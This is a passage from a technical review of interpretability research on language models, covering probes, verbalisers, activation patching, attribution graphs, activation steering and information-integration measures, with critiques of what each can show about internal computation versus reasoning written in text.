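Mendi and Bent used probes to find out when a model decides whether to speak or stay silent. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, can answer at once or reason in writing first. They recorded its activations before the reasoning, at three points during it, and at its end, and trained probes to predict the model's final choice.

Before the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664 and the text baseline's was 0.631, a difference well within the variation between data splits. The probe's AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but it was 0.976 at the end. With only 196 examples, the small differences mean little, but the jump at the end is far too large to be noise.

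Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a second version of the model to give the decision directly. At the same position, before any reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.997 against a text baseline of 0.621. The method can therefore detect a decision at that position, so the low score in the reasoning model is more credible as evidence that it had not yet decided, at least for the short conversations in this test. On full conversations, the probe did find a modest signal before the reasoning. Other studies have found answers in activations before a model writes its reasoning, so the late decision here is not a general rule.

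The score of 0.976 is harder to interpret. The baseline of 0.631 comes from a predictor that sees only the prompt, whereas the final position can also attend to everything the model has written since. If the reasoning ends with "so I should stay silent", a probe placed after it can detect the content of that sentence in the activations. A text classifier given the written reasoning might do about as well. Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision forms late in the reasoning. Their result is consistent with that, but it would look the same if the probe were detecting a decision the model had already written down.

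Their own data suggest that probes do pick up copied text. They also trained probes to identify *why* an interruption was needed, for example because someone had stated a false fact or left a term undefined. In 89 cases, the model wrote a different reason from the one in the dataset. Before the reasoning, the probe's output matched the dataset's reason in 35% of these cases and the written reason in 26%. After the reasoning, it matched the dataset's reason in 20% and the written one in 40%, a shift towards what the model had just written. The categories are blurry, however, since two human annotators agreed on only 38% of examples.

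A low probe score can also mislead. Mendi and Bent found that 27.7% of decisions changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway, compared with 40.3% when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. The first half of the reasoning therefore pulled the model towards its eventual decision, even though the probe at the halfway point was no better than the text baseline. The relevant information may have been at other positions, or in a form that a linear probe could not turn into a decision.

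### Which reasoning steps matter

Nikankin and colleagues report a case where activations do much better than text at identifying which sentences of a written solution matter for the answer. They had five open reasoning models solve mathematics problems and kept only the problems that the model usually got wrong without reasoning. They then deleted sentences from the solutions as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text stayed fairly probable under the model.

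They chose which sentences to try first by measuring how strongly each one influenced the probabilities of later ones. They labeled the sentences removed in a first round as removable and those left at the end as important. They excluded the sentences in between, which makes the classification easier than it would be for a whole solution.

The probe was a small network with one hidden layer that took as input the activations at every layer, averaged over the tokens of one sentence. On a balanced set, where guessing gives 50%, it was right 80–84% of the time. Because attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, these activations cannot contain anything from later sentences. When the model processed each sentence without the text before it, accuracy on the larger problem set fell from 80–83% to 57–73%. Much of the signal therefore depends on how a sentence relates to the text before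 it.

Text-based methods did worse than the probe. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at most 60% when asked to judge a sentence, even with the whole solution in view. Classifiers trained on TF-IDF features and on the output of smaller language models scored between Gemini and the probe. A regression on features such as a sentence's length and position did better than chance but far worse than the probe.

The deletion method does not explain the probe's success. The probe scored 50% with random labels, but it still scored 75% to 83% when the researchers produced the labels by deleting sentences in random order.

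Nikankin and colleagues conclude that activations contain more information about importance than tokens do, but the probe was trained on labelled examples and Gemini was given none. Gemini was also a weak baseline, since deleting sentences by its ranking left more text than deleting them at random, for all five models on both problem sets.

Another of their experiments is more direct evidence against that conclusion. They gave one model's solutions to a different model and trained the probe on the second model's activations. It predicted the first model's labels about as well as before. The second model had received only the first model's text, so this probe is itself a text baseline that uses a large language model to read the text. Nikankin and colleagues take the similar accuracy as a sign that models share a notion of importance, but it also means that a good enough reader can recover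 the property from the words. The probe therefore picks up something that word counts miss, but the experiments give no reason to think that this information is found only in the activations of the model that wrote the solution.

### Stories that contradict themselves

If a model's activations register something that its answers don't, that would also suggest an internal state separate from the text. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel et al., 2025) tested this with 25 pairs of short stories. Both versions of a story contain the same target sentence, such as Mary ordering a cheeseburger, but in one version an earlier passage contradicts it by establishing that she is a vegetarian. The researchers trained linear probes to tell the versions apart at the end of the target sentence and again at the end of the story. They kept both versions of a story on the same side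 of the train-test split, so no probe was tested on one version after training on the other.

They also measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a text is less probable under the model, and asked the models whether the stories were coherent. The table shows how often each measure separated the two versions.

| Model | Probe at target sentence | Probe at end of story | Perplexity of target sentence | Model's own judgement |
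|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 88% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 88% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 69% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 83% | 71% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 85% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 77% | 74% |

On a seven-point scale, Llama 3.1 8B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.26 and the contradictory ones 6.03. Only the 70B version and Qwen3 8B separated the two by more than a point.

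A strength of the design is that the target sentence is the same in both versions, so a probe at its last token can succeed only if attention has brought information there from the earlier passage. But de Langis and colleagues report no text baseline over the whole story, and some wording may be more common in the contradictory versions. They also warn that the probe may be detecting surprise, since plot twists are unexpected too and their stories cannot separate twists from contradictions. The perplexity results fit this concern, because the models' output probabilities already contain much of the same signal.

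The comparison between the probe and the models' judgements is also uneven, because the researchers trained the probe on labelled stories and pointed it at the sentence that mattered, while the models had to find the problem unaided. The lower score at the end of the story doesn't show that the models lost the information either. It may have stayed in the cache at the target sentence, where attention could still retrieve it. A probe reads only one position, so its score doesn't measure what a later computation could retrieve from another.

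Probes did better on events that clash with their setting, such as rain in a desert, than on behaviour that clashes with a character's established traits. General knowledge helps a model detect the first kind of clash, but detecting the second requires connecting two parts of the story. Human readers spent about the same time on the target sentence for both kinds. The probes' scores may therefore depend more on the model detecting that something is improbable than on it combining facts from the story.

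### What the output already gives away

The perplexity column raises a general problem, which is that a probe may read information anyone could get from the model's output probabilities, just as it may read what is plain from the input text. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measures how much of a probe's score remains after removing the part that output probabilities can explain. The probes in the paper predict the model's *loss* at each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability.

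In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss. Carmichael then used a linear fit to remove the part of each that could be predicted from the model's confidence (the probability of its top token) and the length of the activation vector. The correlation between what remained was 0.289. Across 14 models, this control removed 60.3% of the correlation on average.

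Carmichael made the test stricter by also training a small network to predict the loss from the last layer's activations. At the best layer of GPT-2, this control roughly halved the remaining correlation, from 0.288 to 0.140. Shuffled labels gave about 0.01, so a middle layer did contain information about errors that his readings of the output missed. That is some evidence of information internal to the network, though he notes that his measure shows what a linear readout can extract, not what the model uses. These controls also don't compare the probe with a predictor that sees only the input.

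Whether any such signal exists depends on the model. In Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained in nearly the same way, six designs had remaining correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. Three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step in each layer) had correlations of about 0.10. Carmichael followed one of these, with 1.4 billion parameters, through training. It had a correlation of 0.297 early on and later lost it, while its predictions kept improving. Failing to find a signal in one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even one in the same family.

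The practical gain is modest. Carmichael trained a probe on Wikipedia text and then applied it to question answering. It flagged 20% of cases and caught about one in eight of the confident errors that monitoring output confidence missed. Flagging 20% of cases at random would catch about one in five errors of any kind, so the one-in-eight rate alone does not show how useful the probe is.

### Descriptions in words

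A probe can only detect a property that researchers chose in advance. Other methods pass activations from a target model to a second language model, the *verbaliser*, which describes them or answers questions about them in ordinary language. These methods are more flexible, but they make the text baseline more important because the verbaliser can make inferences from text. If the target model is given "the animal that spins webs" and the verbaliser's description mentions a spider, the verbaliser may have recovered only the phrase from the activations and inferred the animal on its own.

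*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether descriptions of a target model's activations convey *privileged* information, which only the target's internal state could supply. In the test, a model receives the target's input text but no activations, so it should perform worse on tasks that require privileged information. On some of the tasks that researchers use to evaluate these methods, the descriptions did not seem to add anything to the input text. Success on such a task cannot show that a description reports what the target model computed.

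A better test would use something the input text does not settle, such as a fact that two models have learned differently. For example, one model might have learned that Russ's wife is Hay and another that she is someone else. If both are given the question "Who is Russ's wife?", a verbaliser that names the person each model has learned must have got the name from the activations, though this wouldn't show that either model goes on to use that information.

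## How can interventions show that a model uses an internal result?

Probes and verbalisers cannot show that a model's answer depends on the information they read from its activations, so researchers intervene on the activations. The conclusions researchers can draw from activation patching depend on which run supplies the activation, which run receives it, and how they score the effect.

### Three runs and a score

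Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and software stores its activations.
2. In the altered run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again. At one chosen layer and position, the software overwrites the activation with the stored one from the clean run, and the remaining layers continue from there.

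The usual score compares the *logits* of the two answers, which are the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. Let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised effect of the patch is

$$E = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}}.$$

A patch that does nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean answer scores 1. Suppose LD is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the altered run and 3 in the patched run. Then $E = (3+3)/(5+3) = 0.75$. The experimenter repeats this for every layer and position of interest to map where the patch matters.

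If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only candidates, the probability of "Paris" would be 99.3% in the clean run, 4.7% in the altered run and 95.3% in the patched run, so the same patch would score 0.96 by probability. A patch that pushes the model further from "Paris", from an LD of −3 to −5, scores −0.25 by logits but only −0.04 by probability, because the probability was already close to zero. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit differences partly because probabilities can hide components that work against the right answer.

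Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden that require the model to name the country each leads. Patching between these prompts finds components that process the person's identity. It misses any component that represents that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

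### Why the text has to stay fixed

Patching is the central test for internal coordination because the altered run and the patched run have identical text. No prompt, plan or earlier reasoning in that text can therefore explain a difference between their outputs.

However, the patch can bring in text from the other run. At the bottom layer, an activation is little more than a word's embedding, so overwriting it amounts to editing the prompt. To test for an unspoken intermediate result, an experimenter therefore has to patch at a layer and position where the model has already derived the result, and rule out that the activation contains only the words from which the model could derive it. For example, if "makes honey" and "pollinates flowers" both lead to "bee", the experimenter can take the activation from one description and insert it into a question that uses the other. According to Pan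 and colleagues, Ye and colleagues (2025) patched between different queries to locate the linking entity in transformers trained on two-hop questions.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The Eiffel Tower example copies a clean activation into an altered run. Researchers call this *denoising*, and it tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the answer. *Noising* copies an altered activation into the clean run and tests whether the original was *necessary* to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show that neither result implies the other, using a small example in which component C produces the answer from the outputs of A and B.

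| How C works | Restore A alone | Disrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Answer stays wrong | Answer breaks |
| C needs only one of them | Answer comes back | Answer survives |

A two-hop question can fall into either row. If the model can get from "spins webs" to "8" only through "spider", disrupting "spider" prevents a correct answer. If it has also learned a direct association between webs and the number eight, it may still answer correctly, even though it derived "spider" and would have used it, so a failed necessity test doesn't show that a result is unused.

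Sufficiency tests are easy to pass at late layers. A component in layer 30 of the clean run has already received clean input from everything below it, so copying its output can restore the answer without restoring any earlier steps. Copying the last layer's activation at the final position always restores the answer completely, but it doesn't show how the model computed that answer.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the common practice of calling a set of components "the mechanism" for a behaviour because replacing them changes the output. Patching shows that this set can shift the output on average, but other sets might do so too. It also doesn't show that the set is necessary, which would mean that the output on a particular input would have been different without those components. Running the test in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda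 advise, provides some of the missing evidence but not all of it.

### Early studies of two-hop questions

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for each hop separately in three LLaMA-2 models. They wrote 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where "the singer of 'Superstition'" describes the linking entity, Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they changed the description, for example by replacing "Superstition" with another song. They then used the logit lens at the end of the description to check whether "Stevie" was more probable with the original song than with the replacement. It was in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

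For the second hop, they intervened on the activations to strengthen the representation of Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in about 60% of cases, again compared with 50% by chance. Both tests succeeded on the same prompt about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

These averages are weak evidence of a connected chain. If the two tests succeeded independently at rates of 70% and 60%, both would succeed 42% of the time, so the observed 40% adds no evidence beyond the separate results. But for up to 23% of the 52 question types, both tests succeeded on more than 80% of prompts. This variation between types fits the later SOCRATES results, where accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of linking entity. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

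Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, asked where in the network each hop takes place. They removed questions that a model could answer with part of the prompt missing, such as "The spouse of the performer is" without the song "Imagine". They then used *Patchscopes*, a method that copies an activation into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to describe the entity the activation represents. In questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the linking entity first became readable at layer 7.7 of 40 on average, at the end of its description, and the final answer at layer 16.9, at the last token. The researchers used a lenient criterion, counting an entity as readable if any of three samples at any target layer succeeded.

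The order suggests a chain but doesn't show that the second step depends on the first. Biran and colleagues came closer to showing this dependence with *back-patching*. They took an activation from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer in the same position of the same prompt, and let the forward pass continue. This test separates internal from scaffolded structure unusually cleanly, because the activation comes from the same text and so cannot introduce a word from another text. It only lets earlier layers work on a result that formed too late for them to use.

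Some back-patch produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions that a model had answered wrongly despite having learned both facts. This supports the idea that a second fact can be stored in layers that the computation has already passed. But a question counts as a success if any pair of layers works, and a model with dozens of layers has hundreds of pairs, some of which might work by luck. The figure is also an upper limit on what back-patching could repair, because choosing the right pair requires knowing the answer. The evidence on timing is also mixed. In four of the six models, the linking entity appeared later when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

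Pan and colleagues summarise later work that found further reasons for failure. Yu and colleagues (2025) traced some errors to late-layer features that promote the linking entity so strongly that it outweighs the correct answer. For example, a model might output "John Lennon" when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Accuracy improved substantially when they added a mechanism that lets lower layers read what higher layers computed at other positions, which fits the back-patching result. Li and colleagues (2024) improved performance by editing particular attention modules.

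### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Patching a whole activation replaces everything it represents at that position. To replace "Texas" alone, an experimenter needs to know which part of the activation represents Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used *attribution graphs* to find such parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

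The researchers first train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs with units that are easier to interpret, called *features*. Features at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$, and features from that layer and all earlier ones jointly reconstruct the MLP's output:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

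JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large numbers of active features, so only a few hundred of the 30 million features are active at any token. People then name the features by looking at the texts that activate them.

For a given prompt, the researchers keep the model's own attention weights fixed and add an *error node* wherever the features fail to reproduce the MLP's output. With these fixed, one feature's direct effect on another's input is the product $A_{s\to t} = a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The graph shows these effects as arrows, and the researchers remove those that contribute little to the output.

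Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt contains a path from Dallas to Texas, and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested these paths in the original model by pushing groups of features to negative values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged.

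The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model output "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas" and did not mention "California", so its text cannot explain the new answer. The swap of "spider" for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides the same kind of evidence.

The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which bypasses Texas. The swap shows that changing the represented state can override this shortcut, at least at the strength the researchers used. It doesn't show how much each route contributes when the model answers "Austin" without intervention. Some swaps to places other than US states needed stronger injections. Lindsey and colleagues think this may mean that those features fit less naturally into the circuit. The experiment also involves only one use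 of "Texas", looking up a capital, so it demonstrates an unspoken intermediate result but not coordination.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues' study of poetry comes closer to coordination. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The graph indicated that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

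One experiment changed these features at the line break while keeping the second line's text the same, and the probability of the last word shifted accordingly. The same change at any other token had no effect. This is a useful control, because a change that only disturbed the model would probably have an effect at other positions too.

The "rabbit" features at the line break also influenced words in the middle of the line. They promoted "like", which leads into the comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them made the model choose a transition that suited "habit" instead. At least two choices, the connecting word and the final word, therefore depended on one result that was not in the text when the line began. The model made these choices in successive forward passes, each attending to the line break, so they show coordination over a line of verse, not within the prediction of a single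 token.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break and let the model write the whole next line. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a line ending in "light", injecting "green" produced a line about a meadow's "verdant green". In one poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "hare", so the injection may carry a meaning as well as a particular word.

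The 70% figure measures how the model responds to an imposed plan. The earlier words in a rewritten line also guide the later ones, so by the last word the model is partly using its own text as a scaffold. The injected words often did not rhyme, so the intervention overrode a constraint the model normally satisfies. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

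### What the graphs leave unexplained

An attribution graph reproduces the model's output on its prompt exactly, but only because error nodes fill in whatever the features miss. Without error nodes, the best transcoder for a small 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original model on 50% of the prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

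Ameisen and colleagues also estimate how much influence on the output passes through features instead of error nodes. With a 10-million-feature transcoder, they report a score of 0.61 for influence they can trace all the way from input to output, and 0.80 on a measure that also counts partial explanations. Removing minor connections makes a graph about ten times smaller but loses roughly another 20% of the explained behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes.

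Because the method fixes the attention weights, it can trace information from one position to another but cannot explain why attention moved it. Suppose a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph can show that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not that attention found that mention because the word before it matched the current word, "Aunt".

The features may also misrepresent the steps. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* studied a small Boolean network whose computation was known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step paths that gave the same results, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this. Such a bias makes computations look shallower than they are, so in the Dallas example it would cast more doubt on the direct path from Dallas to Austin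 than on the path through Texas.

This is why the interventions matter more than the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues found that one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model, but individual predictions can still fail. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Some checks on intermediate features are also guaranteed to succeed by how the researchers apply the intervention, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output.

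### States that the model never reaches on its own

An intervention can produce the expected answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen when researchers patch only one direction of an activation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for a spider and −1 for an ant, but no later layer uses it. The second could affect the answer but is 0 for both animals.

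An experimenter now patches along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The ant's activation $(-1,0)$ has a component of $-1/\sqrt2$ along $v$, and the spider's $(1,0)$ has $+1/\sqrt2$. Replacing one with the other adds $\sqrt2\,v = (1,1)$ to the ant's activation:

$$(-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

The intervention sets the second coordinate to 1, a value it doesn't take for either animal, and the answer changes. The experimenter may conclude that $v$ represents the animal, although $v$ combines a coordinate the model doesn't use with one that never varies without the intervention.

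Patching both coordinates at once would reveal the problem. It turns $(-1,0)$ into $(1,0)$, which has no effect because nothing reads the first coordinate. If a patch along one direction works much better than a patch of the whole component, a likely reason is that it activates an unused pathway. Another check is to compare the patched values with those on ordinary text. Feature injections like those for California need this check too, because researchers often apply them at unusual strengths. In a related experiment on antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at about four times their normal level before the output changed.

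Crude ways of removing information cause similar problems. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, warns that setting a component to zero necessarily takes activations outside their normal range. Replacing the component with its average over many texts is somewhat better, since zero has no special meaning in the network.

Zhang and Nanda tested another common method, which adds random noise to the embeddings of key words instead of replacing the words. When they searched GPT-2 XL for the layers that recall facts, the noise method produced a peak two to five times as high as word replacement did. In a second task, noise made one attention head look harmful, although earlier work had found that the head helps on normal text. They recommend replacing words with similar ones, so that both runs start from text the model could ordinarily encounter. Even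 then, the patched run combines activations from two texts, a mixture that may never occur in normal use.

### Components that make up for a loss

When an experimenter disables one component, others sometimes take over. In a much-studied example, the model should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the output. When researchers disable these heads, backup heads that normally contribute little start copying the name instead.

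The ablation then understates the original heads' effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, if a head normally adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

Because the compensation is partial, an important component can usually still be detected. Sufficiency tests also help, because restoring either the main component or its backup can restore the answer. An experimenter who suspects a backup can disable it together with the main component. Ameisen and colleagues argue that necessity is too strict a standard, since a mechanism can matter to a model's normal operation even if the model could work without it.

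### Several explanations that pass the same test

If a model can produce "8" through either a chain that includes "spider" or a shortcut from "webs", two researchers could find different circuits that both pass a sufficiency test. More data of the same kind would not show that only one circuit is correct, because both exist. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel pathways in almost every prompt they studied.

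A patch that changes the answer through "spider" is evidence that the model can use an internal result, whatever else it does, so answering the question of where structure comes from doesn't require a unique circuit. The existence of other circuits does rule out the stronger claim that the whole answer depended on that result.

Researchers can also disagree about what a single component represents. One of the Texas features responds to texts about law and government in Texas, so the swap might replace the state itself or something narrower, such as "the place governed from Austin". Testing the same swap with a different second hop, such as the state's largest city, would help distinguish these readings. If the model's answer also changed from Houston to Los Angeles, the narrower reading would be much less plausible.

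A related problem affects *causal abstraction*, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm, such as "find the animal, then look up how many legs it has". Researchers choose a function that assigns parts of the activations to the variable "animal", swap those parts between runs, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

If that function can be arbitrarily complicated, the test is too easy to pass. The embeddings of all the words in "the animal that spins webs" determine the animal, so a complicated enough function $\varphi$ could convert them into a pair $(z, r)$, where $z$ is the animal and $r$ is everything else needed to reconstruct the embeddings. The experimenter replaces $z$ with "ant" and converts the pair back into embeddings, which are now those of a prompt about ants. The model answers 6, and the test seems to locate the variable "animal"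 at the bottom layer, before the network has computed anything, because $\varphi$ itself has identified the spider, much as an overly powerful probe can.

Allowing only simple functions, such as linear ones, prevents this, but a linear function will miss any result that the network represents in a more complicated way. The random-weights control for probes is useful here too, because swaps that also succeed in an untrained network are not evidence of what training produced.

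### A steering method that works through the text

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) directly compare what researchers can read from activations with what changes a model's behaviour. They asked three open models to answer mathematics problems without explanation. For each attention head, they averaged the output just before the answer, separately for problems the model got right and problems it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is that head's *correctness direction*.

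Most heads contained some information about correctness. To find those that would affect the output, Dutta and colleagues estimated how pushing each head along its correctness direction would change the logits of the first token. They then selected the eight heads for which this push would most favour first tokens typical of correct answers, and pushed those heads while the model answered new problems.

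The new method raised accuracy on the GSM8K problems from 66.8% to 83.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 76.2% to 89.8% in Qwen3 4B, and from 49.4% to 88.0% in Gemma 4 12B. An older method instead selects the heads from which a probe can best predict correctness. On MATH-500, a harder set, the older method lowered Llama's accuracy from 42.4% to 23.6%, while the new method raised it from 42.4% to 45.2%.

Control experiments support the choice of heads. On the same harder set, pushing eight random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, almost the same as Llama's 40.8% without steering in this comparison. Pushing the selected heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. On GSM8K, reversing the correctness direction reduced Llama's accuracy from 82.9% to 46.8%. These results are strong evidence that a component is not necessarily a good place to intervene just because a property can be read from it.

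These results are not evidence that the models solved the problems internally. Correct answers tended to start with "To", as in "To find the total", and the steering made the models more likely to start that way. The model then wrote out a short derivation, and Qwen's average GSM8K response grew from 68 to 138 tokens. In the settings that Dutta and colleagues compared, the selected heads were also in the last one or two layers, which leaves almost no room for further computation before the next token. The extra work must therefore have happened in later passes, with the written steps as a scaffold.

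The compared settings also pushed the activations by about 16 standard deviations in Llama and 26 in Qwen, far outside the normal range. A simple control would start the reply with "To" and leave the activations alone. If accuracy rose by a similar amount, the heads would matter mainly because they choose the opening word. The intervention changed only activations, but it improved the answers by getting the model to write more text. Even when an intervention succeeds, researchers still need to check what the model wrote between the change and the answer.

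## Can measures of information integration tell the two apart?

Activation patching tests a few chosen components at a time, whereas measures of information integration summarise a whole network by estimating how much information its parts carry together that no single part carries alone. The main studies that apply these measures to a model's activations follow them from one generated token to the next. Each generated token becomes input to the next step, so even a high value measured this way can't separate internal coordination from scaffolded coherence.

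### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

It is 0 if the variables are independent, and 1 bit if $X$ reveals the result of a fair coin toss $Y$.

Now suppose two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, carry information about a target $Y$. *Partial information decomposition* (PID), which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides that information into four parts. Redundant information ($R$) is available from either source, unique information ($U_1$ or $U_2$) from only one of them, and synergistic information ($S$) only from both together:

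$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S,$$
$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2.$$

The information is entirely redundant when both sources and the target are copies of the same coin toss. Each source gives 1 bit about the target, and the two together still give only 1 bit. The second source adds nothing to the first, so $U_2$ and $S$ are zero. The first also adds nothing to the second, so $U_1$ is zero, which leaves 1 bit of redundancy.

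In the exclusive-or (XOR) case, the sources are two independent coin tosses, and the target is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Either toss alone gives no information about the target, so $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are all zero. The two together determine the target, so the synergy is 1 bit.

Redundancy and synergy can both arise without internal coordination. In the earlier example of multiplying a spider's legs by the letters in its name, two computations use the same internal result, so their activations carry the same information about the animal, which counts as redundancy. But their activations would also be redundant if the prompt contained the word "spider" and both computations read it there. Similarly, synergy can come from combining two numbers that the model worked out or two that the prompt states. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information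 decomposition*, also point out that people use "integration" for both, although redundancy means that parts share information and synergy means that they complement each other.

### Following information over time

*Integrated information decomposition* (ΦID), which Mediano and colleagues developed, extends PID to a system that changes. It takes two components at time $t$ and the same two at time $t+1$, and decomposes

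$$I(X^1_t, X^2_t;\; X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1}).$$

At each of the two times, information can be redundant, unique to the first component, unique to the second, or synergistic, which gives $4 \times 4 = 16$ parts. For example, one part describes copying, where information that only one component had at first is later in both. Studies of language models mainly use two of the parts, *persistent synergy* and *persistent redundancy*. At both times, persistent synergy is available only from the two components together, while persistent redundancy is available from either component alone.

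The PID equations don't determine the four parts in general, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to add a definition of redundancy. A common choice is *minimum mutual information* (MMI):

$$R = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}.$$

Riedl and Rosas call MMI standard for normally distributed variables but say that it may not suit others. The choice of definition can change the result considerably. If the target is 1 only when two coin tosses both give 1, the synergy is 0.5 bits under MMI and 0.31 bits under another definition they work through.

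MMI can even give positive synergy where nothing interacts, because it depends on how much information each source gives about the target, not on whether the sources give the same information. Suppose the sources are two independent random bits and the target is the pair of them. Each source gives 1 bit about the target, so MMI counts 1 bit as redundant, although the sources share no information. The total is 2 bits, so the other bit has to be counted as synergy. A definition by Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) counts each bit as unique and gives zero synergy.

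The effect is larger in ΦID. An example is two attention heads that never interact, each of which holds its own random bit and keeps it at the next step. The MMI version of ΦID starts with a table in which each cell contains the smallest mutual information between any of its listed sources and any of its listed targets.

| From (time t) | To either head | To head 1 | To head 2 | To both together |
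|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Head 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Persistent synergy is the sum of the four corner cells and the four central cells, minus the other eight. That gives $4 + 2 - 4 = 2$ bits of synergy between independent heads. Some of the other fifteen parts are negative to compensate. More generally, for any two independent heads, the formula gives twice the information that the less predictable head carries about its own next state. A head whose activity is steady from one token to the next can therefore get a high synergy score without combining any information.

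### How Φ differs from ΦID

The Φ in ΦID comes from *integrated information theory* (IIT), a theory of consciousness that Tononi introduced in 2004. IIT's Φ is a different quantity. It measures how much of its causal structure a system would lose if it were cut into parts in the way that loses the least. According to the theory, this number indicates how conscious the system is.

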